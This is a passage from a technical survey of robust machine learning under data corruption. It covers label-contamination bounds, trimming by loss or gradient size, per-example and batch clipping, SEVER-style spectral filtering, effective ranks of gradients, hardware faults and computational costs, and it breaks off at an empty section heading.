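With clean inputs, it is possible in principle to do better than sε. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, study linear regression with Gaussian inputs in which every label has the same chance ε of being corrupted. The adversary sees the input before choosing the false label. The best possible error is of order

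s · [√(d/n) + ε / √log(nε²/d + e)]

where e ≈ 2.718. Both terms go to zero as n grows, so the parameters can be estimated consistently, meaning to any accuracy given enough data, even if the corrupted fraction stays at 10%. An earlier paper had claimed that this was impossible, and Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues found the error in its proof.

The improvement comes from the largest inputs. If the slope changes by Δ, the clean labels at input x shift by Δx. The adversary can hide a shift of up to about 2.5εs by corrupting a fraction ε of those labels, as in the earlier calculation for two normal distributions. At ε = 1%, it can hide a change in slope of 0.025s where x = 1 but only about 0.006s where x = 4. With one parameter, a good estimator therefore does the opposite of the usual truncation. It discards the examples with small inputs and fits the rest by median regression, which minimises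 the total absolute error.

The second term shrinks very slowly as the number of examples grows. With 500 parameters and ε = 1%, it is about 0.0046s for 500 million examples and 0.0027s for five trillion.

It is probably also out of reach for fast algorithms. In high dimensions nearly all Gaussian inputs have length close to √d, so selecting them by length achieves nothing. The optimal estimator selects large inputs separately along every direction. Like the Tukey median, this takes too long to compute. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues prove that a statistical query algorithm with an error of sδ, where δ is well below ε, needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or queries as precise as estimates from a sample whose size is d to a power of order (ε/δ)². They prove a similar barrier for algorithms based on low-degree polynomials. Median regression, which is also fast, reaches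 an error of s(√(d/n) + ε) when the inputs are clean, and trimming's guarantee is worse than this by a factor of log(1/ε).

The result also depends on the adversary being unable to choose which labels to corrupt. The table gives the best possible error, up to constants, for regression with Gaussian inputs.

| What the adversary controls | Best possible error | Consistent at a fixed ε? |
|---|---|---|
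| the noise in a random fraction ε of labels, without seeing the inputs | s√(d/n) / (1 − ε) | yes |
| a random fraction ε of labels, after seeing the inputs | s√(d/n) + sε / √log(nε²/d + e) | yes, but probably not with a fast algorithm |
| which labels to corrupt, and their values | s√(d/n) + sε | no |
| inputs and labels, under Huber contamination | s√(d/n) + sε | no |

In the first row, wrong labels have much the same effect as a smaller sample. If half the labels are wrong, the error doubles, as it would with a quarter of the data. In the third row, the adversary can concentrate on the examples with large inputs, and the advantage of clean inputs disappears.

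The last two rows are the same, so corrupting the inputs as well doesn't raise the best possible error, but it defeats the simple methods that reach that error. Median regression gives each example a weight equal to the size of its input. In the example above, the corrupted point has weight 100 and the nine clean points have a combined weight of 45, so median regression returns w = 0. An attacker can make the error arbitrarily large by moving the corrupted point further out and giving it a suitable label.

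### Trimming while a neural network learns

A large neural network can fit wrong labels as well as right ones, and by the end of training both may have losses near zero. Trimming can still work because networks tend to learn the right labels first. When Shen and Sanghavi made 40% of the labels wrong in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network was more accurate on the clean examples in the early passes through the data. They therefore cut training short in the first four rounds of trimming and restarted the network from random parameters each time.

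The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10. With systematic errors, every mislabelled example of a class has the same wrong label. The researchers trimmed five percentage points more than the true share of wrong labels.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Trimming by loss | Training on clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, systematic | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| 40%, systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
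| 50%, random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 70%, random | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |

These gains are large, including for systematic errors, whose gradients point in similar directions. But the inputs were clean, and nobody designed the errors to evade trimming.

Shen and Sanghavi also tried a backdoor attack, which does corrupt inputs. They added a small mark to images from other classes and labelled them as a target class, so that marked images made up 5% of that class. The network assigned at least 96% of marked test images to the target class after ordinary training, but at most 1.3% when 2% of the training data was trimmed in each round. The defence performed poorly without early stopping. The attack was a standard one, but an attacker who expected trimming could look for marked images that a network learns early.

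Robust losses can reduce the influence of high-loss examples without removing them. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) shows that many of them amount to passing the ordinary loss f through a function that is steep near zero and flattens out as f grows. Training then alternates between fitting the model and giving each example a weight equal to the function's slope at its loss. If the function is the smaller of f and a cutoff c, the weight is 1 below c and 0 above it, which is trimming. If the function is 1 − e^(−f) and f is the log loss, the weight equals the probability that the model gives to the label. An example whose label gets a probability of 1% then has a hundredth of the weight of one that the model fits perfectly.

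Talak and colleagues adjust the cutoff during training so that the average weight matches the share of data the user expects to be clean. Their method reconstructed a three-dimensional scene after they corrupted 80% of the training pixels. They also prove that when there are outliers, it can converge from a larger region than SGD. However, they found it hard to relate convergence to the fraction of outliers, so the theorem gives no error bound in terms of ε to compare with SEVER's.

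Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, define a property of loss functions called the variation ratio and prove that a smaller ratio makes a loss more robust to wrong labels. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that several established robust losses still let the network memorise wrong labels, with accuracy rising quickly early in training and later stalling or falling.

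### Text generation

In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) raise the idea that truncation might replace SEVER because it scales better. They cite the SEVER paper and the epsilon-contamination model, and say they chose truncation because it was one of the few robust procedures scalable enough for large text-generation datasets. They did not run SEVER for comparison.

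The main task was writing headlines for news articles. Of 300 training headlines checked by hand, 35% contained facts missing from the article, such as the day of the week. A model trained on such headlines learns to make up facts. The headlines with unsupported facts had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, and made up more than 80% of the examples with a loss above 40.

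Loss truncation first trains on all the data, because losses mean little at the start. It then keeps a histogram of the last 10,000 losses and skips every example whose loss falls in the top fraction c. For the headlines, Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6, so they skipped more than half of the data. They justify the method with a bound on the total variation distance between the model's outputs and the human-written ones:

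distance² ≤ ½ · (excess log loss on the remaining data) + 2c + c²

If c is 1% and the model fits the remaining data perfectly, the distance is at most 0.14. At c = 0.6, the setting they used, the last two terms of the bound add up to 1.56. The distance can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that setting, and the support for the method comes from its experimental results.

The quality score rose from 0.58 to 0.70, but the diversity score fell from 0.98 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is best. In a second version, Kang and Hashimoto generated many headlines per article and chose one from the tenth with the lowest loss. Readers rated these as slightly more factual than the human-written headlines (3.79 against 3.63), but the diversity score fell to 0.12.

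A high loss can also mean that many words would have been suitable. *Error Norm Truncation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a score that also depends on the probabilities of the other words. The score is the length of the difference between the model's vector of predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the actual word and 0 for every other word. Suppose the actual word has a probability of 0.1, which gives a log loss of 2.3. If nine other words also have a probability of 0.1 each, the score is 0.95. If a single other word has the remaining 0.9, the score is 1.27. A cutoff of 1.1 would drop only the second case, in which the model gives a high probability to a word that differs from the training text. At the start of training, the probabilities are spread thinly over the whole vocabulary, so every score is close to 1 and the cutoff drops nothing.

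Li and colleagues tested both methods on English–French translation by adding pairs in which the translation was a copy of the source sentence. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations. The amount of noise is given relative to the size of the clean dataset.

| Added noise | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Error norm truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36.5 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
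| 10% | 34.9 | 33.2 | 33.3 |
| 30% | 30.6 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 28.6 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

At high noise levels, error norm truncation recovered about half of the lost quality, and loss truncation recovered much less. At 10% noise, the level closest to the small ε of the contamination model, both did worse than ordinary training. On eight translation tasks without added noise, loss truncation averaged 29.9, ordinary training 30.1, and the better version of error norm truncation 30.6.

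All these text experiments are small by current standards. The largest model was GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model with fewer than a billion parameters.

### Rare examples that are correct

Trimming by loss can damage a model even when all the data are clean. Suppose that in some context 95% of writers use one word and 5% use another, and both are correct. A perfect model gives the two words losses of 0.05 and 3.0. If trimming discards 5% of the examples, it discards every use of the second word. After retraining, the model gives that word almost no probability, so its loss rises further and trimming keeps discarding it. Error norm truncation has the same problem, because the second word's score is 1.34, close to the maximum of 1.41.

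The theoretical version of SEVER would remove nothing from this dataset, because the gradients would pass its variance test. Trimming by loss has no such test, and neither does the simplified version of SEVER used in the experiments.

Shen and Sanghavi found that removing too many examples can reduce accuracy. On a small sample of MNIST with 10% systematic label errors, ordinary training reached 92.4% accuracy. Trimming 15% of the data raised this to 92.7%, but trimming 20% lowered it to 91.1% and trimming 25% lowered it to 90.6%.

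Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels*, point out that the discarded examples may be clean, and that even a mislabelled image can contain useful information. Trimming can also keep mislabelled examples, because some of them had small losses when the researchers made 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong in a way that depended on the image. Their method alternates during training between dropping the high-loss examples and including them at a reduced weight. Rare examples and high-loss mislabelled ones therefore both keep some influence on the model.

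## Truncation by gradient size: clipping and discarding large gradients

Trimming by loss misses corrupted examples like the one at x = 100, which the model fits well even though they strongly influence it. Limiting gradient length catches such examples, whether the input or the label is corrupted. It doesn't catch corrupted gradients of ordinary length that share a direction, and in d dimensions these can move the average by about ε√d. How much that matters depends on the effective rank of the clean gradients.

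### Clipping each example or the whole batch

Per-example clipping multiplies each gradient g by

min(1, τ/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is its length and τ is the threshold, so only gradients longer than τ shrink. Clipping at a running quantile resets τ during training, for example to the median length of the last few hundred gradients. Trimming by gradient length discards the longest gradients altogether.

To stabilise neural network training, developers commonly clip the average gradient of a batch rather than each example's gradient. This limits the size of the step but doesn't correct its direction. Suppose four examples have gradients of 1, 1, 1 and −97 along some line. Their average is −23.5, and clipping it to length 1 gives −1, a full step in the wrong direction. Clipping each example's gradient to length 1 before averaging gives 0.5, and discarding the longest gradient gives an average of 1.

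If 1% of the examples are corrupted and a batch holds 512, over 99% of batches contain at least one corrupted example. Batch clipping might help if most batches were clean instead.

*Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision*, by Boyang Liu and colleagues, compares these operations on CelebA, a set of face photographs. The network predicted the positions of features such as the eyes and mouth, and the researchers corrupted some of the training labels. The scores are R² on clean test data, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

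| Corrupted labels | Ordinary training | Batch clipping | Per-example clipping | Trimming by gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, from a wrong linear rule | −2.33 | −2.22 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 40%, from a wrong linear rule | −32.2 | −32.8 | −1.60 | 0.86 |
| 40%, sign reversed | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 40%, coordinates swapped | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Batch clipping made almost no difference. Trimming did better than per-example clipping, which is plausible because a clipped gradient still contributes a vector of length τ. However, trimming by loss scored within about 0.01 of trimming by gradient length throughout. The inputs were clean, so the experiment didn't test corrupted inputs, where trimming by gradient length should have the advantage.

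### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold limits the adversary but distorts the clean data. Suppose the clean gradients average zero, as they do at the best parameters. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the gradients can give them all length τ and the same direction, which shifts the average by ετ. Clipping the clean gradients can add a second error. They cancel before clipping, but if the longest ones mostly point one way, shortening them leaves a remainder. Any gradient longer than τ has length at most ‖g‖²/τ, and the average of ‖g‖² is V, so this remainder is at most V/τ. Together,

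error ≤ ετ + V/τ

The right-hand side is smallest at τ = √(V/ε), where each term equals √(εV). With V = 10,000 and ε = 1%, the threshold is 1,000 and each term is 10. This threshold is ten times the typical length of a clean gradient.

The theorem of Jiang and colleagues uses essentially this threshold. Their algorithm clips one gradient per step, reduces the step size linearly over the run, and returns the final parameters rather than an average of all the parameters it visited. Let L be the largest curvature of the loss, R the limit on the initial distance from the best parameters, and s² a limit on the average squared length of the gradient noise. (This s is unrelated to the label noise of the previous section.) The threshold is the larger of 4LR, which keeps the true gradient from being clipped, and a second term that is about s/√ε on a long run. With T steps and failure probability δ,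 the excess loss is at most

1024·LR²·(ε + ℓ/T) + 256·sR·√(ε + ℓ/T), where ℓ = log(8/δ)

On a long run with small ε, the second term dominates and the bound is of order R·s·√ε. The theorem also covers noise with infinite variance, as long as some moment of order m between 1 and 2 is finite. The exponent of ε then falls from ½ to (m − 1)/m. With m = 1.5 and ε = 1%, the factor rises from √ε = 0.1 to ε^(1/3) ≈ 0.22.

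Jiang and colleagues prove the lower bound by constructing one-dimensional problems in which the useful information comes from rare samples that an adversary can replace. At finite variance, and if LR is not too small, any algorithm has an excess loss of at least about 0.18·sR√ε with probability at least ¼. The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 1,400.

Those constants matter at realistic levels of corruption. Smoothness alone ensures that the starting parameters have an excess loss of at most LR²/2. The first term of the upper bound exceeds this unless ε is below about 0.05%, so at ε = 1% the theorem's guarantee is no better than the one for the untrained parameters. The theorem does show how the error scales, and SEVER's theorem is also most useful when read this way.

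### A threshold that follows the data

The clipping theorem requires the user to know L, R, s and ε in advance. *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (Merad and Gaïffas, 2023) sets the threshold at a quantile of the gradient lengths at the current parameters. The threshold therefore falls as the model improves and its gradients get shorter. A fixed threshold low enough for the end of training can make the start very slow.

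Their contamination model is close to Huber's. Each incoming gradient has a probability ε of coming from an arbitrary distribution, which may change with the current parameters. For a smooth, strongly convex loss, they use the quantile 1 − ε and small steps. In the long run, the root-mean-square distance from the best parameters is then at most

6·ε^(1 − 1/m)·B / κ

Here m ≥ 2 is the order of a finite moment of the noise length, B is the size of that moment at the best parameters, and κ is of the order of the smallest curvature. With m = 2, B is at least √V, so the bound is again of order √(εV), divided by the curvature. With m = 4, the factor √ε improves to ε^(3/4). For non-convex losses, a similar bound holds for the length of the true gradient.

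Merad and Gaïffas call the dimension dependence poor, since B generally grows like √d. They suggest that a threshold based on the gradients' spread in the direction where they vary most might reduce it, but say that estimating this threshold would take too much data and computation for SGD. Such a threshold would also require the kind of directional information that spectral filtering uses.

The bound requires κ to be positive, which limits ε. In linear regression, the gradient noise grows with the distance from the best parameters. For 128 Gaussian features with variance 1, κ is positive only when ε is below about 0.2% with m = 2, or about 1% with m = 4.

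The practical version computes the quantile from the stored lengths of recent gradients. Because some of these lengths come from corrupted gradients, Merad and Gaïffas recommend a quantile below about 1 − 2ε, or the median if ε is unknown. In their strongly convex experiments, the best settings were even lower, between the 10th and 20th percentiles. Most gradients then have the same length after clipping, so each example has roughly equal influence on the update. If the task is to estimate a mean, this equal influence leads to the geometric median, which has the ε√d error described earlier.

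On synthetic linear regression with 128 features, the running quantile converged quickly to an accurate answer. Fixed thresholds converged more slowly, and Huber's robust loss failed when the inputs were corrupted. On logistic regression, no method came close to the true parameters. With small neural networks and 2% corruption, the running quantile reduced the test loss more steadily than fixed thresholds did. The experiments included no spectral method. Merad and Gaïffas knew of no implementation of the nearest candidate, a filter for streaming data.

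### The effective-rank comparison

The published bound for clipping exceeds SEVER's by about the square root of the effective rank. Neither paper makes this comparison. We get this factor by setting s² = V, the smallest value the clipping theorem allows, treating the allowed distances as equal, and dropping the constants.

At ε = 1% and effective rank 10,000, the clipping term is 10σ and the SEVER term is 0.1σ. At effective rank 25, the clipping term is 0.5σ and the SEVER term is still 0.1σ. A low effective rank doesn't by itself make clipping more accurate. If V stays at 10,000, the clipping term is 10 at both ranks, while the SEVER term rises from 0.1 to 2 because σ rises from 1 to 20.

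These are upper bounds, and clipping can do better with a lower threshold. The estimate V/τ for the distortion of clean gradients was crude, because it allowed all the longest ones to point the same way. If the directional variance is σ², they can't. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradients longer than τ contribute at most σ times the square root of their share of the data, and that share is at most V/τ². The distortion is therefore at most σ√V/τ. Balancing this against ετ gives

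τ = √(σ√V/ε), with each error term equal to √(εσ√V)

This exceeds σ√ε by only the fourth root of the effective rank. At effective rank 10,000 the error term is 1σ instead of 10σ, and at effective rank 25 it is about 0.22σ instead of 0.5σ. The planted gradients of length 100 also cause an error of 1σ, so at effective rank 10,000 an attack can actually produce the remaining gap above σ√ε.

The calculation covers a single average of many gradients near the best parameters, with σ and V known. It isn't a theorem about a whole training run. There is some support for it in Das, Nagaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Streaming Heavy-Tailed Statistical Estimation with Clipped SGD*, who study clipping on heavy-tailed data without corruption. For smooth, strongly convex losses, their error after T steps is of order

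√([V + σ√V · log(log(T)/δ)] / T)

Earlier analyses multiplied all of V by a logarithm of 1/δ. The sharper analysis multiplies only σ√V by this logarithm, the same quantity as in the single-step calculation. The proof by Jiang and colleagues adds the number of corrupted gradients to the logarithm. If the sharper analysis also allowed this, the contamination term would fall from √(εV) to √(εσ√V), but that is a conjecture.

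### When clean gradients have similar lengths

The bounds so far allow for a few extremely long clean gradients. If no clean gradient is longer than G, we can set τ = G. Clipping then doesn't change any clean gradient, and the corrupted ones can shift the average by at most about εG.

Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, turn this into a bound for a full run. If k of T gradients are corrupted and G is known, the total excess loss compared with any fixed parameters u is of order

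‖u‖·G·(√T + k)

up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by T gives an average excess of order ‖u‖·G·(1/√T + ε), which is proportional to ε instead of √ε. In a run of a million steps, up to about 1,000 corrupted gradients add no more than the ordinary √T term. Clipping isn't sufficient for this result, because parameters that have no size limit can grow exponentially after even small corruptions. The algorithm therefore also penalises large parameters. Zhang and Cutkosky prove a matching lower bound, but there the adversary chooses the true gradients too, so it doesn't rule out a better method for independent data.

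Trimming has a similar guarantee. *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* proves that discarding the longest fraction ε of gradients in each batch gives an error of order ε√d. If the lengths of clean gradients are all close to √V, the error is more precisely of order ε√V. This is smaller than SEVER's σ√ε when the effective rank is less than 1/ε, which is 100 at ε = 1%.

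| Method and assumption | Order of the error | Effective rank 25 | Effective rank 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEVER, bounded variance | σ√ε | 0.1σ | 0.1σ |
| Clipped SGD, published theorem | √(εV) | 0.5σ | 10σ |
| Clipping, single-step calculation | √(εσ√V) | 0.22σ | 1σ |
| Clipping or trimming, similar clean lengths | ε√V | 0.05σ | 1σ |

The figures are for ε = 1% and omit constants. The last row can be below σ√ε because that lower bound comes from distributions with rare, very distant points, which can't occur when the points have similar lengths. Spectral filters can also benefit from lighter tails, but only if the user knows the clean covariance, which is rare for gradients. Truncation by length therefore has a better guarantee than SEVER for light-tailed data with a low effective rank.

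### Effective ranks in neural networks

Most available measurements describe the shape of the gradient spectrum (the variances along successive directions), not V/σ². *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) found that these variances roughly follow a power law in networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, before and after training. That is, the variance along the k-th direction is roughly proportional to k^(−a) for some exponent a. In a model with a billion parameters, V/σ² depends very strongly on a.

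| Exponent a | Effective rank | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63,000 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 310 | 18 |
| 1 | 21 | 4.6 |
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) notes that when the exponent is above 1, measures of effective dimension stay of order one however large the model is. In the 2022 measurements, though, a few of the largest variances depart slightly from the power law, and the effective rank is sensitive to these departures because σ² is the largest variance. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) finds that individual layers follow power laws with different exponents.

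*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports that 96 to 107 directions hold 95% of the gradient variance in three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. If k directions hold 95% of V, the one with the most variance must hold at least 0.95V/k, so the effective rank is at most k/0.95, or about 113 here. The published clipping bound would then be up to 11 times SEVER's, and the single-step calculation would put the factor at about 3. These figures are only suggestive, because they come from 200 pieces of text per model and the gradients appear to be taken with respect to the model's internal activations, not its parameters.

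Measurements on one part of a network can also understate the effective rank of the whole. *Spectral Lens* (2026) computes one gradient per text sequence for a single weight matrix, and notes that the spectrum depends on the matrix. A model's total variance is the sum of the variances of its matrices, but its σ² may be little more than the largest σ² of any one matrix. A hundred matrices with an effective rank of 20 each could therefore have a combined effective rank of up to 2,000.

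The rank may also change during training. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) treats a rise in the effective rank of last-layer gradients as a sign that a network is memorising wrong labels. If the rank does rise as the network starts to fit the corrupted data, clipping's guarantee weakens relative to SEVER's.

Overall, these results make an effective rank in the tens or hundreds more plausible than one of 10,000, at least within a single layer. The question is still open for the full gradient of a large language model.

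### Wrong labels

When only labels are corrupted, we can filter examples by a simpler quantity than the full gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of example i is αᵢWᵢ, where αᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and Wᵢ is the derivative of those outputs with respect to the parameters. A wrong label changes αᵢ but not Wᵢ, so the main algorithm in *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* discards the examples in each batch with the largest ‖αᵢ‖. With squared loss, this is the same as trimming by loss. With the usual classification loss, ‖αᵢ‖ is the score that error norm truncation later used for text.

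Suppose ‖αᵢ‖ is at most k on clean examples and the size of Wᵢ is at most C. After trimming, no remaining corrupted example has ‖αᵢ‖ above k, and the paper's lemma then implies that the error in the average gradient is at most 4εCk. In classification, k can't exceed √2, so at ε = 1% the bound is about 0.057C. C can grow with the dimension, though the paper presents the bound as nearly independent of the number of parameters. In linear regression, for example, Wᵢ is the input itself, whose length is about √d for d Gaussian features.

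On CIFAR-10 image classification with half the labels wrong at random, ordinary training reached 44.6% accuracy, trimming by loss 72.2% and trimming by ‖αᵢ‖ 74.2%. The gap between the two trimming methods was larger when 45% of the labels were wrong and each class had one fixed wrong label, with trimming by loss reaching 59.0% and trimming by ‖αᵢ‖ 71.4%. Batch clipping was no better than ordinary training in either case.

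Clipping is weaker than trimming here because it limits a mislabelled example's influence without removing it, as Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) show for linear classifiers in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*. In logistic regression, if the model assigns probability p to an example's label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score has size 1 − p. This never exceeds 1, so the usual loss already limits each label's influence on the score. Clipping lowers the limit, but a mislabelled example still has the full permitted influence however badly it fits. Menon and colleagues prove that for some linearly separable data, random label errors make the best classifier under the clipped loss no better than guessing.

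Their alternative clips only the derivative of the logarithm in the loss −log p. If p is below 1/τ, the pull becomes τp(1 − p), which goes to zero as p does. With τ = 2 and p = 1%, clipping reduces the pull from 0.99 to about 0.02. This is close to trimming by loss, except that badly fitting examples lose influence gradually. In a synthetic test with 10,000 clean points, adding 50 outliers with corrupted inputs moved the best parameter from infinity to zero under both the logistic loss and its clipped version, but had little effect under the alternative.

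The table shows their test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random label errors. This experiment uses batch clipping, although the theorem concerns clipping one example at a time.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Batch clipping | Clipping inside the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.4% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 61.4% | 56.7% | 83.6% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 72.2% |

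Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026) found in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization* that per-example clipping can help against random label errors when fine-tuning language models. Zeroth-order training saves memory by never computing a gradient. It moves all the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along a random direction and uses the change in each example's loss to estimate the slope. The researchers clipped each slope at a limit c. Averaged over the random directions, an example with a gradient of length c keeps 68% of its weight, and one with a gradient ten times as long keeps 8%.

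On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, clipping raised accuracy from 68.1% to 73.7% when 30% of the training examples were randomly mislabelled. The mislabelled examples had larger gradients, so the method clipped them more often. At 50% mislabelling, clipping no longer helped, because clean and mislabelled examples had become hard to tell apart.

Clipping also helped without added noise, raising accuracy from about 81% to 83%. Gollapudi and colleagues traced this to mislabelled and ambiguous examples in the original data. Discarding the 10% of examples with the highest loss and retraining gave a similar but slightly smaller gain. A robust one-dimensional average of the slopes, which limits the extreme values in each batch, gave almost no gain. The clipped models were overconfident, with an average gap of 11 to 14 percentage points between their confidence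 and their accuracy, compared with 2 for the unclipped model.

With ordinary gradients and no added noise, per-example clipping raised accuracy only from 87.8% to 88.2%, and batch clipping raised it to 88.6%. The larger benefit therefore seems specific to zeroth-order training, where clipping also limits the noise from the random directions. None of these experiments included an attacker.

### Hardware faults

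Batch clipping is more clearly useful when the computation is faulty than when the data is. A processor error can corrupt the gradient of an entire batch, so ε here is the fraction of faulty steps, which may be tiny. Averaging over a batch of b examples also divides the total variance of each clean step's gradient by b. When examples are corrupted, averaging doesn't improve the √(εV) bound, because the share of batches with a corrupted example initially grows in proportion to b and cancels the reduction in variance.

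In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits during the matrix multiplications of language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults raised the length of the batch gradient from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. Without clipping, one such gradient could permanently stop training, because the optimiser divides each step by a running average of squared gradients. Once that average became infinite, the parameters stopped changing.

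With batch clipping, training continued, but the clipped gradients still pointed in wrong directions and the loss rose temporarily after a fault. The damage depended on how often faults occurred. In the smallest model, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 without faults, 4.33 with faults in one step in 100, 4.77 with faults in one step in ten and 7.38 with faults in every step. When a gradient had infinite length, clipping multiplied the whole batch by zero, and the optimiser continued on momentum alone.

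In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the researchers triggered faults about once every 100 steps, each lasting up to five steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest, which set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. These rates are stress tests, and faults are much rarer in practice. Google reported disruptions from such faults about every one to two weeks when training its Gemini models, and Meta reported six in a 54-day run.

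Altenbernd and colleagues got better results by repeating suspicious steps. Their detector flags a step when the size of the parameter update jumps suddenly, taking into account any jump in gradient length, and it adds about 1% to the running time. Repeating the flagged steps brought the final loss back to its fault-free level in all three models, although they did not let faults recur during the repeat. Repeating a step doesn't help with corrupted data, because a corrupted example produces the same gradient every time.

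## The cost of spectral filtering in large models

SEVER uses every example's whole gradient and retrains the model after each removal. This was manageable in tests with a few thousand examples and features. With a billion parameters, it takes a lot of memory and computation, and the theory requires far more examples than most datasets contain.

### Storing the gradients

For a dataset of n = 1 million examples and a model with d = 1 billion parameters, SEVER's matrix of gradients has 10¹⁵ entries. At two bytes per entry, the matrix takes up 2 petabytes, and reading it once at 10 gigabytes a second takes about 56 hours. Trimming by gradient length stores one number per example, or 2 megabytes in total.

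*Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) reports that storage significantly limited the scale of earlier applications of robust statistics, including SEVER.

### Finding the top direction

The covariance matrix would be even larger, with 10¹⁸ entries. Power iteration finds its top eigenvector without forming the matrix. We start with a random vector u and repeat three steps.

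1. Take the dot product of u with each centred gradient.
2. Multiply each centred gradient by its dot product and add up the results.
3. Rescale the sum to length 1 and use it as the new u.

Each round scales the part of u along each eigenvector in proportion to the variance in that direction, so u gradually turns toward the direction of greatest variance. For the four gradients (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the variance is 4 along the diagonal and 1 perpendicular to it. Each round therefore scales the part of u along the diagonal by four times as much as the perpendicular part. Starting from (1, 0) and leaving out the rescaling, the sums are (10, 6), (136, 120) and (2080, 2016), which approach the diagonal in direction.

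The number of rounds needed depends on how far the largest variance exceeds the others. In the example with 10,000 parameters, the planted gradients have a variance of about 100 along their shared direction, compared with 1 in other directions. A random starting vector has only about 1% of its length in the shared direction, but after two rounds that part is 100 times as long as the rest. If the two largest variances are nearly equal, power iteration is slow to separate their directions, but either direction gives almost the same variance.

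Power iteration also avoids storing the matrix. We can compute each gradient, use it in steps 1 and 2, and discard it, so only a few vectors of 2 gigabytes each stay in memory. But every round of power iteration then recomputes the gradient of every example, so ten rounds take ten passes over the data. Practical training methods typically make a single pass, as Diakonikolas and colleagues note. For a model trained that way, finding one direction would take about ten times as much computation as the training itself. SEVER also retrains the model after each round of removal, so the four rounds in its regression experiments imply five training runs.

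When there are fewer gradients than parameters, we can also use an exact method based on the n × n table of dot products between centred gradients. The table's top eigenvalue is n times that of the covariance matrix, and we can use its top eigenvector to combine the gradients into v. For 100 gradients, the table has only 5,050 distinct entries, however large the model.

### Filtering many directions at once

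An adversary can place outliers in d perpendicular directions and force the filter to handle them one direction at a time, which can take up to d rounds, as *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) points out. Each round takes time of order nd, so the worst-case total is of order nd², both up to logarithmic factors.

*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) gave the first method to avoid this. The method starts with a guess for the mean and looks for weights on the points that make the spread around the guess small in every direction. If such weights exist, the weighted average is accurate. If they don't, the calculation that rules them out also shows which way the true mean lies, and gives a new guess that is closer by a constant factor. For a fixed ε, the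 running time is nearly proportional to nd, the size of the data. However, Dong and colleagues put its dependence on ε at 1/ε⁶. At ε = 1%, that is a factor of 10¹², which is larger than the factor of d it replaces in a model with a billion (10⁹) parameters.

Dong and colleagues removed the factor by changing the outlier score. Their quantum entropy score for a point x is

(x − μ)ᵀ U (x − μ), where U = exp(αC) / trace(exp(αC))

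Here C is the covariance matrix and α is a setting. The score is a weighted sum of the squared distances from the mean along the eigenvectors of C, where a direction with variance λ gets a weight proportional to e^(αλ). When α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d, as in trimming by size. When α is very large, only the top direction counts and the score is SEVER's. Dong and colleagues found that values in between worked better than either extreme.

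Suppose the adversary in the 10,000-parameter example splits the planted gradients into ten groups along perpendicular axes. The variance is then about 11 along each of these axes and 1 in the other 9,990 directions. With α = 1, the ten axes get 96% of the total weight. Every planted gradient scores about 960 and a typical clean one about 1, so a single round can remove all ten groups. A filter that uses only the top direction may need ten rounds.

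The full algorithm runs in nearly linear time for every ε, and its error under strong contamination is of order σ√ε plus sampling noise. It approximates the scores well enough with a power series and a random projection, so it never forms U. According to the survey by Diakonikolas and Kane, another group reached nearly linear time independently. The outlier-detection experiments of Dong and colleagues went up to 8,192 dimensions, far fewer than a language model has.

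### How many examples the theory needs

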